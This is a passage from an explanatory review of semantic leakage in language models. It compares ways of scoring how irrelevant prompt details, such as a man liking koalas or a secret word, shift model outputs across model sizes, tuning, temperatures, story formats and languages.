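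Copying shows that the prompt influenced the output, sometimes unduly, but it isn't evidence that the model has brought in an association. Gonen and colleagues delete the prompt when a model repeats it before answering, and they acknowledge that this can miss partial repetitions. Köprü and colleagues use a setting during generation that makes tokens less likely to be repeated. A stricter filter would discard every output that contains the concept, but this would also remove leaks such as one in the original study, in which GPT-4o gave "ant-covered chocolate" as the favourite food of a man who likes ants. Reporting the Leak-Rate with and without outputs that contain the concept would show how much the rate depends on them.

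### Do people agree with the score?

Gonen and colleagues asked two annotators, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to compare the outputs. For each of the 109 prompts, the annotators saw the concept, with the two outputs in random order, and decided which output was closer to the concept, or that neither was. They judged outputs from GPT-4o and the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, each at the temperature where leakage was highest by the automatic scores.

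The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings. Take any two of the 109 items. If both annotators see more leakage in the first than in the second, they agree on the order of those items. If one sees more in the first and the other sees more in the second, they disagree. With *C* agreements and *D* disagreements over all possible twosomes, and leaving ties aside,

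$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.68. Their agreement with the BERTScore differences was 0.39 on average, when the researchers counted similarities within 0.03 of each other as equal. If there were no ties, these values would mean that about 84% and 70% of pairs, respectively, were in the same order. The percentages are only rough here because annotators choosing among three verdicts produce many ties.

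Human and automatic scores agree more closely on average than on individual items. For GPT-4o, the human Leak-Rate was 71.8%, compared with 70.5% from SentenceBERT, 78.6% from BERTScore and 84.9% from OpenAI's embeddings. For the Llama model, the human rate was 66.7% and the automatic rates were between 71.2% and 77.3%. Part of the gap comes from ties. People often decide that neither output is closer, which pulls the score towards 50%, while the automatic methods almost never produce a tie unless the outputs are identical.

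So an automatic Leak-Rate seems good enough to show that a model leaks, but much less reliable for deciding whether a particular answer is a leak. The check also covers only half of the definition, because the annotators judged whether an output was closer to the concept but not whether the influence was undue. An annotator could correctly pick "landscape architect" as the answer closer to "green" and still think it a sensible answer.

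### Measuring the size of a shift

Reporting the average difference in similarity is the simplest way to keep the information that Leak-Rate discards. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, did this for concepts that the prompt forbade the model to mention. For example, they might ask a Llama model to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives, then compare the result with a description from a prompt that didn't mention knives. The forbidden words disappeared from the outputs, but similarity to the forbidden concept was 0.012 higher than in the comparison texts (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021).

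A difference of 0.012 means little without knowing how much such differences vary. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.23, a small effect by the usual rules of thumb. If the differences followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.23 would correspond to a Leak-Rate of about 59%. The 59% alone wouldn't show whether there were many slight shifts or a few large ones among many ties. The design also included prompts that forbade a different, unrelated concept. Such controls could provide a better baseline than 50%.

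Chen and colleagues skip the output and measure the probabilities of the next word. In their study of gender, they give a model a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." They add up the probabilities of the female tokens that could come next, such as "She", to get *P(F)*, and do the same with male tokens for *P(M)*. They then compare the odds with those after a generic control sentence:

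$$\Delta\mathrm{LOR}=\log\frac{P_{\text{test}}(F)}{P_{\text{test}}(M)}-\log\frac{P_{\text{control}}(F)}{P_{\text{control}}(M)}$$

A tiny constant added to each probability prevents division by zero. Suppose the control gives 10% to female tokens and 20% to male ones, and the test sentence gives 16% to each. The odds go from 0.5 to 1, so the shift is log 2, or about 0.69. A shift of zero means the odds haven't changed.

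This method can detect an influence too weak to change the word the model picks, and it needs no repeated sampling. It measures only the relative size of the influence. If the female odds double, the score is 0.69 whether the pronouns are likely or have probabilities so close to zero that they will hardly ever appear. Instruction-tuned models give these tokens negligible probabilities at that point, so Chen and colleagues could use the method only on four base models. The method also misses everything after the first token, and the researcher has to know in advance which words to count. That is easy for "she" and "he", but for the koala prompt the researcher would have to list eucalyptus, bamboo, leaves and every other food that might indicate a leak, and would miss any leak that wasn't on the list.

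### Sorting outputs into classes

Scoring is easier when the possible answers fall into a few classes that can be counted. Chen and colleagues also asked models to state a person's likely gender, and a program labelled each answer female, male or neutral by looking for words such as "woman" or "his". The score is the share of answers that match the stereotype after the test prompt, minus the same share after the control. When the researchers had a Claude model check 18,240 of the labels, it found 57 errors. In every case the program had labelled a gendered answer neutral, for example because its word list didn't include "women". This simple program works because the prompt asks for gender outright, and it would be useless for scoring a story about Coral.

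For mood, Köprü and colleagues use a classifier that had learned from Twitter posts, partly because chatbots may use emojis. It estimates how likely a text is to be negative, neutral or positive. If the added opening has mood *l*, the pair scores

$$EL=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } P_{\text{test}}(l)>P_{\text{control}}(l)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Because of the word "otherwise", ties score 0 here, whereas they score 0.5 in Leak-Rate. If the openings have no effect on a model and it gives identical outputs in 20% of pairs, half of the remaining 80% go up by chance, so the model scores 40%. In general, if a share *t* of the pairs are ties, a score of (1 − *t*)/2 means no leakage. Köprü and colleagues mistakenly interpret 50% as no leakage, which makes leakage look smaller than it is and favours models that often give identical outputs. This may not matter much in their study, because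 they sampled ten outputs per prompt and a tie requires two texts with exactly the same estimated mood. They also ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and tests whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones, so their evidence doesn't rest on the 50% mark alone.

A mood classifier catches a shift in tone that involves no shared subject, but it misses a shared subject that doesn't affect the tone. If a woman loses her keys and the model then generates a sentence about her passion for collecting antique locks, the subject has clearly leaked, but the mood is neutral. The classifier can also confuse subject and mood, since an enthusiastic sentence about crime novels may contain many grim words. Three annotators with backgrounds in linguistics judged the influence of mood without knowing which mood the researchers had inserted, and their agreement was above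 85% in every category.

### Letting a reader guess

Embeddings and word lists are poorly suited to a long story, where an association can be spread over the setting, the names and the plot. Holtzman and West instead have a second language model read the text. It matches a secret word to one of two stories, a two-alternative forced choice in which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Readers can favor one position. When the researchers showed stories in only one order, the model DeepSeek V3.2 picked the first story 76% of the time. They therefore present every pair in both orders, so that a reader who always picks the first story is right exactly half the time. The 15 secret words give 105 pairs of stories, and each pair has two possible target words and two orders, for a total of 420 trials.

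The zero point is much more reliable here than with Leak-Rate, because both stories come from prompts with the same wording and a different secret, so neither prompt length nor an extra sentence can reveal the answer. Scores far below 50% are also informative, since a reader who is nearly always wrong must be responding to something in the text. This happened when models avoided a secret so strongly that the other story looked like the better match. Holtzman and West therefore test for departures from 50% in both directions. However, their test treats the 420 trials as independent even though they all reuse the same 15 stories, so the true uncertainty is larger than the *p*-values suggest.

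The result also depends on how good the reader is. Claude Opus 4.6 matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 87% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepSeek itself. A score near 50% may therefore mean that the association is absent or that the reader missed it. No human readers took part in a formal test.

In free guessing, which is harder, the reader gets one story and up to 20 attempts to name the secret word, and can see its earlier wrong guesses. In one case it began with "chaos" and reached "entropy" on the fourth attempt. There are thousands of possible words, so a correct guess is strong evidence and a failure is weak evidence. For example, a reader who sees ships, storms and a lamp and keeps guessing "ocean" gets no credit if the word was "lighthouse". Models also have favourite subjects, so the test needs stories written without any secret as a control. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was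 told to hide its word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, even for words as unrelated as "violin" and "copper". But when the word was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. The two procedures also rank models differently, because a theme can be strong enough to pick out a story but too general to identify the word from.

### A model as judge

The most flexible option is to describe the effect to a language model and ask it for a score. *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures priming this way. A model reads either a vivid paragraph on a theme, such as an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical text as a control. After some neutral conversation, it does a creative task, such as inventing a name. GPT-4o-mini then compares the two results and scores the theme's influence from 0 to 100. The instructions cap the score at 20 if no word echoes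 the theme, and at 40 if the theme shows in only one respect, such as setting or mood. The judge also deducts 5 to 10 points for features that appear in the control result as well.

A judge of this kind can recognise an indirect echo and grade its strength, which no word list could do. But its marks are hard to interpret. All 17 models averaged between 42 and 52. The researchers checked the scoring by repeating it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the top 11 and bottom 2 places in the ranking stayed the same. But that ranking combines priming with two other tests on which the models differed far more, so its stability is only weak evidence that the priming marks are reliable.

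Two model judges could also agree with each other but not with people. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.159 between human reviewers' creativity scores and those of model judges. Creativity is probably harder to judge than the presence of an Arctic theme, but the result is a good reason to compare a model judge with human readers before relying on it.

### What would people score?

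Leak-Rate compares a model's outputs only with other outputs from the same model, although semantic leakage is defined relative to natural text. If people completing the same 109 prompts had a Leak-Rate of 65%, only about 7 points of GPT-4o's 71.8% would be undue under that definition. Nobody seems to have published the human rate, although a few dozen volunteers could complete the prompts in an afternoon.

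The existing human comparisons measure other things. Ren and Wang had 40 people sort words into living and nonliving things and found that they responded faster to words they had already seen, but response times can't be placed on the Leak-Rate scale. Qin and colleagues report that five doctoral students scored 100% on all three of the study's tests, including priming. The priming score is puzzling because the highest band for that test ends at 95, and it doesn't show how strongly the themes influenced what the students wrote.

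The closest parallel comes from medicine. In *Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI*, Nadkarni and Omar gave 47 clinicians and medical students short case descriptions, with or without one striking detail, and four possible diagnoses for each. In one case, a young man has had a fever, a cough and aching muscles for five days. The most probable diagnosis is an ordinary respiratory infection, but the added detail, a recent trip to Nigeria, suggests malaria. Across 21 cases, the detail raised the share of people who chose the diagnosis it suggested from 2.0% to 27.8%. For 22 language models, the share rose from 1.4% to 84.9%.

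The human shift can serve as a baseline for the models' shift. The models moved by 83.5 points and the people by 25.8, so the same detail moved the models about 58 points more. These numbers don't carry over to the koala example, because a trip to Nigeria does make malaria more likely, and choosing from four options is very different from finishing a sentence. The researchers had also switched off the models' reasoning, which might otherwise have helped them discount the detail. But the same subtraction would work for Leak-Rate once someone collects the human answers.

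## Which models show the most leakage?

No model leaks most on every measure, because the ranking changes with the prompts and the scoring method. In the studies that report Leak-Rates, every model's average on English prompts is above 50%, so the models differ only in how much they leak. Instruction-tuned Llama models usually leak more than their base versions. It is less clear whether larger models leak more than smaller ones, because results differ across four studies.

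### The first 13 models

Gonen and colleagues tested three GPT models and ten Llama models from 2023 and 2024. The models' average Leak-Rates across temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 ranged from 61.2% to 85.5%, depending on the model and the similarity method. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Among the GPT models, GPT-4o leaked most by BERTScore (76.9%) and SentenceBERT (70.4%). GPT-4 leaked least by both methods, and the older GPT-3.5 came in between, so leakage didn't consistently rise or fall with each generation. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of these models, so we can't tell from them whether size affects leakage.

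The Llama models are more informative because Meta released each one in a base version and an instruction-tuned version. These are the BERTScore Leak-Rates, with sizes in billions of parameters (B):

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 72.6% | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4% | 71.5% | 1.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9% | 75.4% | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6% | 78.1% | 8.5 |
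| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 76.3% | 4.7 |

All the differences except the one for Llama 2 13B are statistically significant. In every pair, the tuned version also scored higher under the other two similarity methods, although the 13B models differed by only 0.1 points under SentenceBERT.

Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative. "Eucalyptus leaves" is less generic than "pizza", so a model that has learned to avoid generic answers might draw on whatever detail is in the prompt. They haven't tested this. A test could score versions of a model saved at different points during tuning, and check whether leakage rises as the answers to the control prompts become more specific.

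### Temperature

The Llama models leaked most at temperature 0, and lower temperatures generally meant more leakage. Suppose that, after the sentence about koalas, a model gives "eucalyptus" a probability of 60% and "pizza" 40%. The probability of "eucalyptus" drops to about 57% at temperature 1.5, but rises to 69% at 0.5 and 100% at 0. If "pizza" were the more likely word instead, a temperature of 0 would remove the leak. The Llama results therefore suggest that the leaking word was often the model's first choice. High temperatures also make outputs more random, which would pull any Leak-Rate towards 50%.

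The GPT models showed no clear trend. Gonen and colleagues point out that OpenAI's service gave different outputs on repeated calls even at temperature 0, so the temperature setting may not have worked as expected.

Tuning might also increase leakage by concentrating probability on a few answers, much as lowering the temperature does. Holtzman and West note that tuned models add little randomness of their own. If this explanation is right, the gap between base and tuned models should shrink at temperature 0, where both give only their most probable output. If the gap stayed the same, the explanation about specific answers would be more plausible.

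### Four answers about size

The original study shows no consistent effect of model size on leakage. Across four series of models (Llama 2 and Llama 3, each in base and tuned versions) and three similarity methods, the largest model in a series leaked more than the smallest in seven of 12 comparisons and less in five.

Smilga expected small models to leak less because they might not have learned the necessary associations. She tested tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On the original 109 prompts, the smallest scored 69.3% by BERTScore and the largest 74.8%. On her colour prompts, the scores were 60.7% and 73.4%. Most of this increase came between the two smallest models, as the 1.5B model scored 75.2% and 71.8%, close to the 7B model. The 3B model had the highest BERTScore on both suites, but mostly because it repeated the prompt. The 5.5-point gap on the original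 prompts is weak evidence that larger models leak more, because with one output for each of 109 prompts, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points.

Smilga concludes that the trend toward more leakage in larger models is "not strictly linear", but later papers cite her for the stronger claim that larger models leak more. On her prompts with names and set expressions, the smallest model leaked more than the largest, scoring 71.2% against 60.8% by BERTScore and 70.6% against 64.9% by SentenceBERT. One prompt in this group was "Ivory is a student. Her favorite color is", which a model completed with "white".

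Köprü and colleagues found that leakage of mood mostly falls as models get larger. They tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion, all in base and tuned versions. Among the tuned Llama models, the leakage score on the web-based prompts fell from 80% to 66% as size increased. The largest model leaked less than the smallest in seven of the eight combinations of family, version and prompt set. The exception was the Llama base models on the hand-written prompts, where scores stayed between 73% and 75%.

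The largest model scored lower on semantic leakage than the smallest in all eight series. Among the Llama base models, the score fell from 83% in the smallest to 69% in the largest on the hand-written prompts, and from 75% to 65% on the web-based ones. The decline was less steady in Qwen2.5, where the base models scored 91%, 79% and 84% on the hand-written prompts, from smallest to largest.

Holtzman and West found the sharpest change, in the opposite direction. In their secret-word test, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, but readers matched the 70B model's stories correctly 84% of the time. For Google's Gemma 3, accuracy was 59% at 4 billion parameters and 83% to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep better track of the secret word over a long text, and that they have more possible stories to choose between, so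 a slight influence can tip the choice.

| Study | Prompts | Models compared by size | Score | As size increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gonen and colleagues | 109 hand-written test prompts | Llama 2 and 3, 7B to 70B | Leak-Rate, three similarity methods | No consistent direction |
| Smilga | The same 109, plus colour prompts | Tuned Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Leak-Rate, two similarity methods | Usually lowest in the smallest model, but no steady rise |
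| Köprü and colleagues | Irrelevant openings with a mood, hand-written and from the web | Llama 3, 1B to 8B; Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | Mood classifier; Leak-Rate with SentenceBERT | Both scores mostly fall |
| Holtzman and West | Stories written with a secret word | Llama 3, 3B to 70B; Gemma 3, 4B to 27B | Two-alternative forced choice | Sharp rise |

### What could explain the conflict?

Smilga tested three of the same models as Köprü and colleagues: the tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. This overlap makes it easier to see where their results differ.

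| Prompts and similarity method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 109, BERTScore (Smilga) | 69.3% | 75.2% | 83.0% |
| Original 109, SentenceBERT (Smilga) | 77.5% | 79.4% | 73.9% |
| Colour prompts, SentenceBERT (Smilga) | 61.2% | 69.6% | 80.3% |
| Hand-written mood prompts, SentenceBERT (Köprü) | 87% | 78% | 79% |
| Web-based mood prompts, SentenceBERT (Köprü) | 91% | 87% | 79% |

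On the original prompts, leakage rises steeply with model size when measured with BERTScore. With SentenceBERT, the 3B model leaks less than the 0.5B model, as Köprü and colleagues found, so part of the conflict seems to come from the scoring method. On the colour prompts, leakage still rises with model size under SentenceBERT, but the 3B model often copied the colour from the prompt. Köprü and colleagues discouraged repetition during generation, which may have prevented the 3B model from copying in their study.

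The prompts also differ in what can leak. Smilga measured closeness to a short concept such as "red". An opening like "I lost my keys on the way here" has no single concept, so the comparison was presumably with the whole sentence. Smilga also stopped each output at 10 tokens, whereas Köprü and colleagues allowed up to 128 and kept only the first sentence. A longer sentence gives a weak model more chances to return to the subject of the keys.

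Size may also have two opposing effects. A larger model has learned more associations, which should increase leakage, but it may also be better at ignoring irrelevant details, which should reduce it. If so, the effect of size would depend on the concepts in the suite. Even a small model may have learned that koalas eat eucalyptus, so larger models would leak less on prompts that mention koalas. They would leak more on prompts with obscure associations, which small models would not have learned. None of the four studies separates these effects.

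Neither explanation accounts for Holtzman and West's results. The tuned Llama 3 8B model had the highest BERTScore Leak-Rate of all 13 models in the original study, yet its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no detectable leakage in the story test. An 8B model can leak, so something about the story test must hide or prevent leakage. The choice of reader is a likely cause. By default, each model read its own stories, so a small model may have written a story full of clues and then missed them. Holtzman and West used two strong outside readers only for their five main models, which did not include the small ones. Having Claude Opus 4.6 read the stories by the 3B and 8B models would be an easy way to check this.

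Tuning may interact with size too. Ren and Wang tested how much more easily a model completes a sentence with a word it has already seen. Across Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, this benefit grew with size in base models and shrank in tuned ones. The mood scores from Köprü and colleagues show a similar pattern. On the web-based prompts, tuning raised the Llama scores by 14 points at 1 billion parameters, 8 points at 3 billion and 5 points at 8 billion. As the Qwen2.5 models got larger, the change went from +6 points to +2 to −2. Their semantic scores for Llama don't fit this pattern, because the gap between base and tuned models on the same prompts grew from 9 points to 13. Even if tuning and size do interact, that can't explain why Smilga's results differ from those of Köprü and colleagues on the same tuned Qwen2.5 models.

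Tuning alone has a less consistent effect than either paper's summary suggests. Köprü and colleagues report that tuning reduces leakage of mood. On the hand-written prompts, it did so in three of six pairs. Llama 3B, for example, fell from 75% to 67%. They acknowledge that tuning increased leakage of mood in five of six pairs on the web-based prompts. Their semantic scores support the original finding for Llama, where the tuned model leaked more in five of six comparisons, but the tuned Qwen2.5 model leaked more in only two of six.

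### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would run every suite on the same models and score every output with every method. Qwen2.5 would be a good place to start because it comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, each in a base and a tuned version, for a total of 14 models. Testing a second family, such as Llama, would show whether the results were specific to Qwen.

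Each model would complete the original, colour and mood prompts at the same temperatures and with no repetition penalty. Only the tuned models would write the secret-word stories, because base models are poor at following such instructions. The original, colour and hand-written mood suites have about 1,000 test prompts in total, so ten outputs per prompt would produce roughly 140,000 short texts, plus the controls.

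The researchers would then calculate Leak-Rates with at least two similarity methods, first including and then excluding outputs that copy the concept, and run the mood classifier on the same texts. The same strong reader would do the forced-choice test for all models. It could judge short completions as well as stories. For example, it could see the foods a model chose for a man who likes koalas and for a man who likes mice, and decide which list was for the man who likes koalas.

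If leakage rose with model size under one score and fell under another for the same outputs, the scoring method would explain the disagreement. If the direction changed between suites under the same score, the difference would come from the prompts. If the strong reader did well on small models' stories, the rise that Holtzman and West report would mostly reflect better reading by larger models.

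Two extra sets of prompts would help to explain the results. One would test each association directly, for example by asking what koalas eat, so that researchers could analyse only the associations that the model has learned. The other would contain details that should affect the answer, such as a man being a vegetarian. If a model's answers didn't reflect those details either, its leakage score would be low because it makes little use of any details in the prompt.

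### Models released in 2026

Chen and colleagues published the latest Leak-Rate study in October 2026, but the newest model they tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. Nobody seems to have published a Leak-Rate for a model released in 2026, although several studies have measured related effects.

In Holtzman and West's story test, readers matched stories correctly 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 42%, below chance, for GPT-5.4. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary outputs of more capable models carried more traces of confidential information from the prompt. They also found that these traces increased over the later stages of training in OLMo-3-32B, an open model.

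Earlier messages in a conversation usually affect larger models less. *AMEL* reports effect sizes of 0.34 for GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for GPT-5.2 when models judge something after a run of one-sided messages. Among the Claude models, the effect was 0.22 for Haiku 4.5, 0.18 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.17 for Opus 4.6. The Gemini 2.5 models showed the opposite pattern, with effects of 0.27 for Pro and 0.18 for the smaller Flash, though from fewer trials.

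*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether facts that a chatbot has stored about a user intrude on unrelated questions. Failure rates for 18 models, mostly from late 2025, ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a reasoning version of Qwen3. Size again had no consistent effect. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed about equally often, while the larger of OpenAI's two open models failed more often than the smaller. These rates are higher than a user would normally see, because the researchers searched for prompts that caused failures and counted a failure if any of three outputs went wrong.

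Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether the models used stored facts when they were relevant. GPT-4o brought in irrelevant facts in only 13% of cases but failed to make full use of relevant ones in 53%. Like Smilga's smallest model, it may have scored well on leakage partly because it made little use of the context. Claude Opus 4.5 brought in irrelevant facts in 18% of cases and failed to make full use of relevant ones in only 2%, so a model can use relevant facts reliably without often bringing in irrelevant ones.

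### Does it help to tell a model to ignore irrelevant details?

Köprü and colleagues contradict themselves on whether an instruction can reduce mood leakage. They write in the abstract that prompting cannot mitigate it, but in the introduction they list among their contributions the finding that it can, especially in tuned models.

The results support the abstract. The researchers told six tuned models to ignore any information not relevant to the request, then repeated the test. On the hand-written prompts, leakage fell in two models, rose in two and stayed the same in two. On the web-based prompts, it fell in two and rose in four. The largest drop was from 65% to 60%, for the 8B Llama model on the hand-written prompts, but the same model's leakage rose from 66% to 70% on the web-based ones. The largest change was an increase from 75% to 86% for the 1.5B Qwen model. Across all 12 comparisons,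 leakage rose by an average of one percentage point.

This was a single, rather vague instruction, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. Pulipaka and colleagues had more success with stored facts and larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models to ignore stored facts unless strictly necessary reduced the intrusions but also made them less likely to use relevant facts. The balance was better with a more detailed instruction to sort the facts into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones before using them.

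## Does leakage appear in longer texts, other styles and other languages?

Most of the Leak-Rates above come from short English completions. Gonen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for stories and recipes and tested prompts in Chinese and Hebrew, and they found leakage in every case. Results were less consistent in later experiments with secret words, where the same model can leak strongly in stories and not at all in short jokes.

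### Stories and recipes

For the stories, the researchers used 23 children's names that also have an ordinary meaning. Coral's story took place by the sea. A girl called Melody lived in a town called Harmonyville and played her violin to a sad bird. The Leak-Rate was 78.7% by BERTScore, 76.1% by OpenAI's embeddings and 60.9% by SentenceBERT. The researchers deleted the name wherever it appeared, even as a common noun, so these scores don't depend on its repetition.

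The SentenceBERT result is weak evidence on its own. It is equivalent to 14 of the 23 names scoring 1 and the other nine scoring 0, and 23 tosses of a fair coin would produce at least 14 heads about one time in five.

In the recipe prompts, the user wanted to cook with a blue, green, red, white or yellow pan. GPT-4o suggested blueberry pancakes for the blue pan and chicken alfredo for the white one, saying that white pans are often non-stick and ideal for creamy dishes. Peppers, tomatoes and paprika appeared far more often with a red pan, asparagus with a green one and lemon with a yellow one. This is a clear case of undue influence, since a pan's colour doesn't affect what anyone can cook in it. But the researchers chose these five colours because they are easy to connect with food, so the result doesn't show how often an arbitrary detail would affect a recipe.

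Recipes are also awkward to score automatically, because "red pepper" may be a leak, whereas "red pan" just repeats the request. Gonen and colleagues removed phrases like "red pan" and, using ten recipes per colour, got Leak-Rates of 74% with both BERTScore and OpenAI's embeddings and 58% with SentenceBERT.

Embeddings seem to work less well on longer texts in general. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tested embedding models with sets of three texts: an English original, a near-copy with one change of meaning (such as "doesn't believe" for "believes") and a translation of the original. A good embedding model should place the translation closer to the original than to the altered copy. Accuracy fell by about 15% from single sentences to paragraphs in one collection and by 16% in another. Only one sentence in each paragraph had changed, so a leak confined to one sentence of a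 story could be just as hard to detect. Leaks that shape a whole story, like Coral's, should be easier to detect.

### Chinese, Hebrew and mixed prompts

Gonen and colleagues translated the whole suite into Chinese and Hebrew with the help of native speakers. Idioms and names caused the most trouble. In a language without the idiom "cold feet", a literal translation would describe a woman whose feet were cold. The literal meaning would then be part of the story, so the prompt would no longer test whether an unused meaning leaks. In such cases, the researchers wrote a new prompt around an idiom from the other language, with its own context and control.

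Each name has to sound like a name and have a meaning. For "Rye", the Chinese version used a plausible name that means "little wheat". The Hebrew version sometimes used a related name, such as Lake for River, and sometimes a different name with a clear meaning. The suites in the three languages are therefore similar but not identical, and a difference of a few points between them may come from differences in the prompts.

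The researchers also made mixed prompts, which begin in Chinese or Hebrew and end in English. GPT-4o answered the koala prompt with "eucalyptus" or "eucalyptus leaves" in Chinese, Hebrew and both mixtures. Human annotators found Leak-Rates between 70.6% and 78.4% in these four settings, close to the 71.8% they found in English. The largest Llama 3 model scored 66.5% in Chinese and 61.5% in mixed Chinese and English, but its Hebrew was too poor to score.

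The mixed prompts are the most informative about the cause. They never contain the English word "koalas", yet the model still writes "eucalyptus" in English. A link between two English words that often occur together can't explain this by itself. The model must also connect the Chinese or Hebrew word for koala with its English associations.

Automatic scores for GPT-4o's Hebrew were lower than human ones: 53.5% by SentenceBERT, 60.6% by BERTScore and 67.2% by OpenAI's embeddings. Two studies suggest this is because the scoring models work less well in Hebrew. Across more than 275 languages, Michail and colleagues found that embedding models did better in languages with more training text, with rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.77 in two collections, and worse where the software splits words into more pieces. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond N-Grams*, put Hebrew below 0.1%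 of GPT-3's training data and point out that languages like it fuse several units of meaning into one word, which produces many rare forms. They also collected about 20,000 human judgments of summaries in eight languages and found that scoring models trained specifically to evaluate text agreed with people better than other neural methods, a group that includes BERTScore.

Automatic scores can also be too high. For Llama's mixed Chinese and English prompts, they ranged from 79.4% to 85.6%, at least 18 points above the human rate. Gonen and colleagues expected automatic scores to be more reliable here, because both the concept and the output are in English. One possible cause is that a model sometimes translates the Chinese sentence instead of completing the English one. Its output then contains "koalas", which an automatic method would count as a leak. The researchers marked six such examples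 out of 109 as neutral, which would account for only about three points of the gap.

Translation also limits which associations a suite can find, since most of the concepts were chosen by people thinking in English. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that scores on a knowledge test written in Chinese had a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of the models in Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of an English test. A leakage suite written from scratch by Chinese speakers might likewise reveal associations that the translated one misses. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed methods for other languages and for long contexts as future work.

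### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West tested longer texts differently, by forbidding the association. They used 15 secret words: five objects (umbrella, lighthouse, violin, cactus, telescope), five abstract ideas (justice, patience, entropy, nostalgia, freedom) and five words meant to be neutral (bracket, Tuesday, copper, margin, invoice). As described earlier, the writer had to keep its secret word out of a story. The guesser, in this test a second copy of the same model, then matched a word to one of two stories.

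The secret word did not appear in any story, but the guesser's accuracy differed from 50% for all seven models. This table also includes a stricter instruction for the writer to avoid all themes, images and words associated with the secret.

| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to actively hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
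| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The instruction draws attention to the secret, so the secret is not irrelevant in the way that koalas are. But the instruction also forbids any hint, so the secret's influence on the story is clearly unintended. The influence is less clearly unintended in another version of the experiment, where the prompt said only "Your word is 'violin'" before asking for a story, because a human writer might well take that as a request for a story about a violin. Accuracy in this version was 97% to 100% for four of the five models tested.

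The order to keep the secret helped Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, reducing accuracy by 20 to 27 points. Opus scored 78% with or without it.

The results also hold for other words, though less strongly. With 15 nouns, such as "panel" and "gear", drawn at random from a list of fairly common English words, the four models that had scored above 70% scored between 60% and 70%. These words have weaker associations than "violin" or "lighthouse", so we would expect a smaller effect.

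### What a score below chance means

Scores far below 50% are also a sign of influence. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a case from forensic psychiatry in which a man suspected of theft appeared to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and he picked the wrong set every time, over more than ten trials. Someone who couldn't tell would be right about half the time, and would have only a (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of giving ten wrong answers in a row. The man therefore almost certainly knew which set was worth more.

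In the story test, the writer's avoidance misleads the guesser, which isn't pretending. When Opus had to hide "patience", for instance, it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and drives off at over ninety. A writer hiding "copper" has no reason to show such impatience, so the "copper" story looks like the better match for "patience".

We can put a number on how informative the guesses are. If a guesser is right with probability *p*, whichever story is the right one, each answer carries

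$$I(p)=1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about which story is right. This is zero at 50% and the same for *p* as for 1 − *p*. Llama's 79.3% is worth about 0.26 bits, and GPT-5.4's 8.8% under the stricter instruction is worth about 0.57. Telling GPT-5.4 to hide the word therefore left more information in its stories than Llama's stories contained when it was told only not to reveal the word.

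An average close to 50% can be misleading for the same reason. GPT-5.4's 41.9% combines words that the guesser nearly always matched (100% for "entropy" and 86% for "justice") with words it nearly always got wrong (0% for "bracket" and 4% for "copper"). A slightly different list of words could have averaged exactly 50% and looked like no leakage. Psychologists face a similar problem when people fake a disability. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that many fakers deliberately answer at random, so the usual test misses them.

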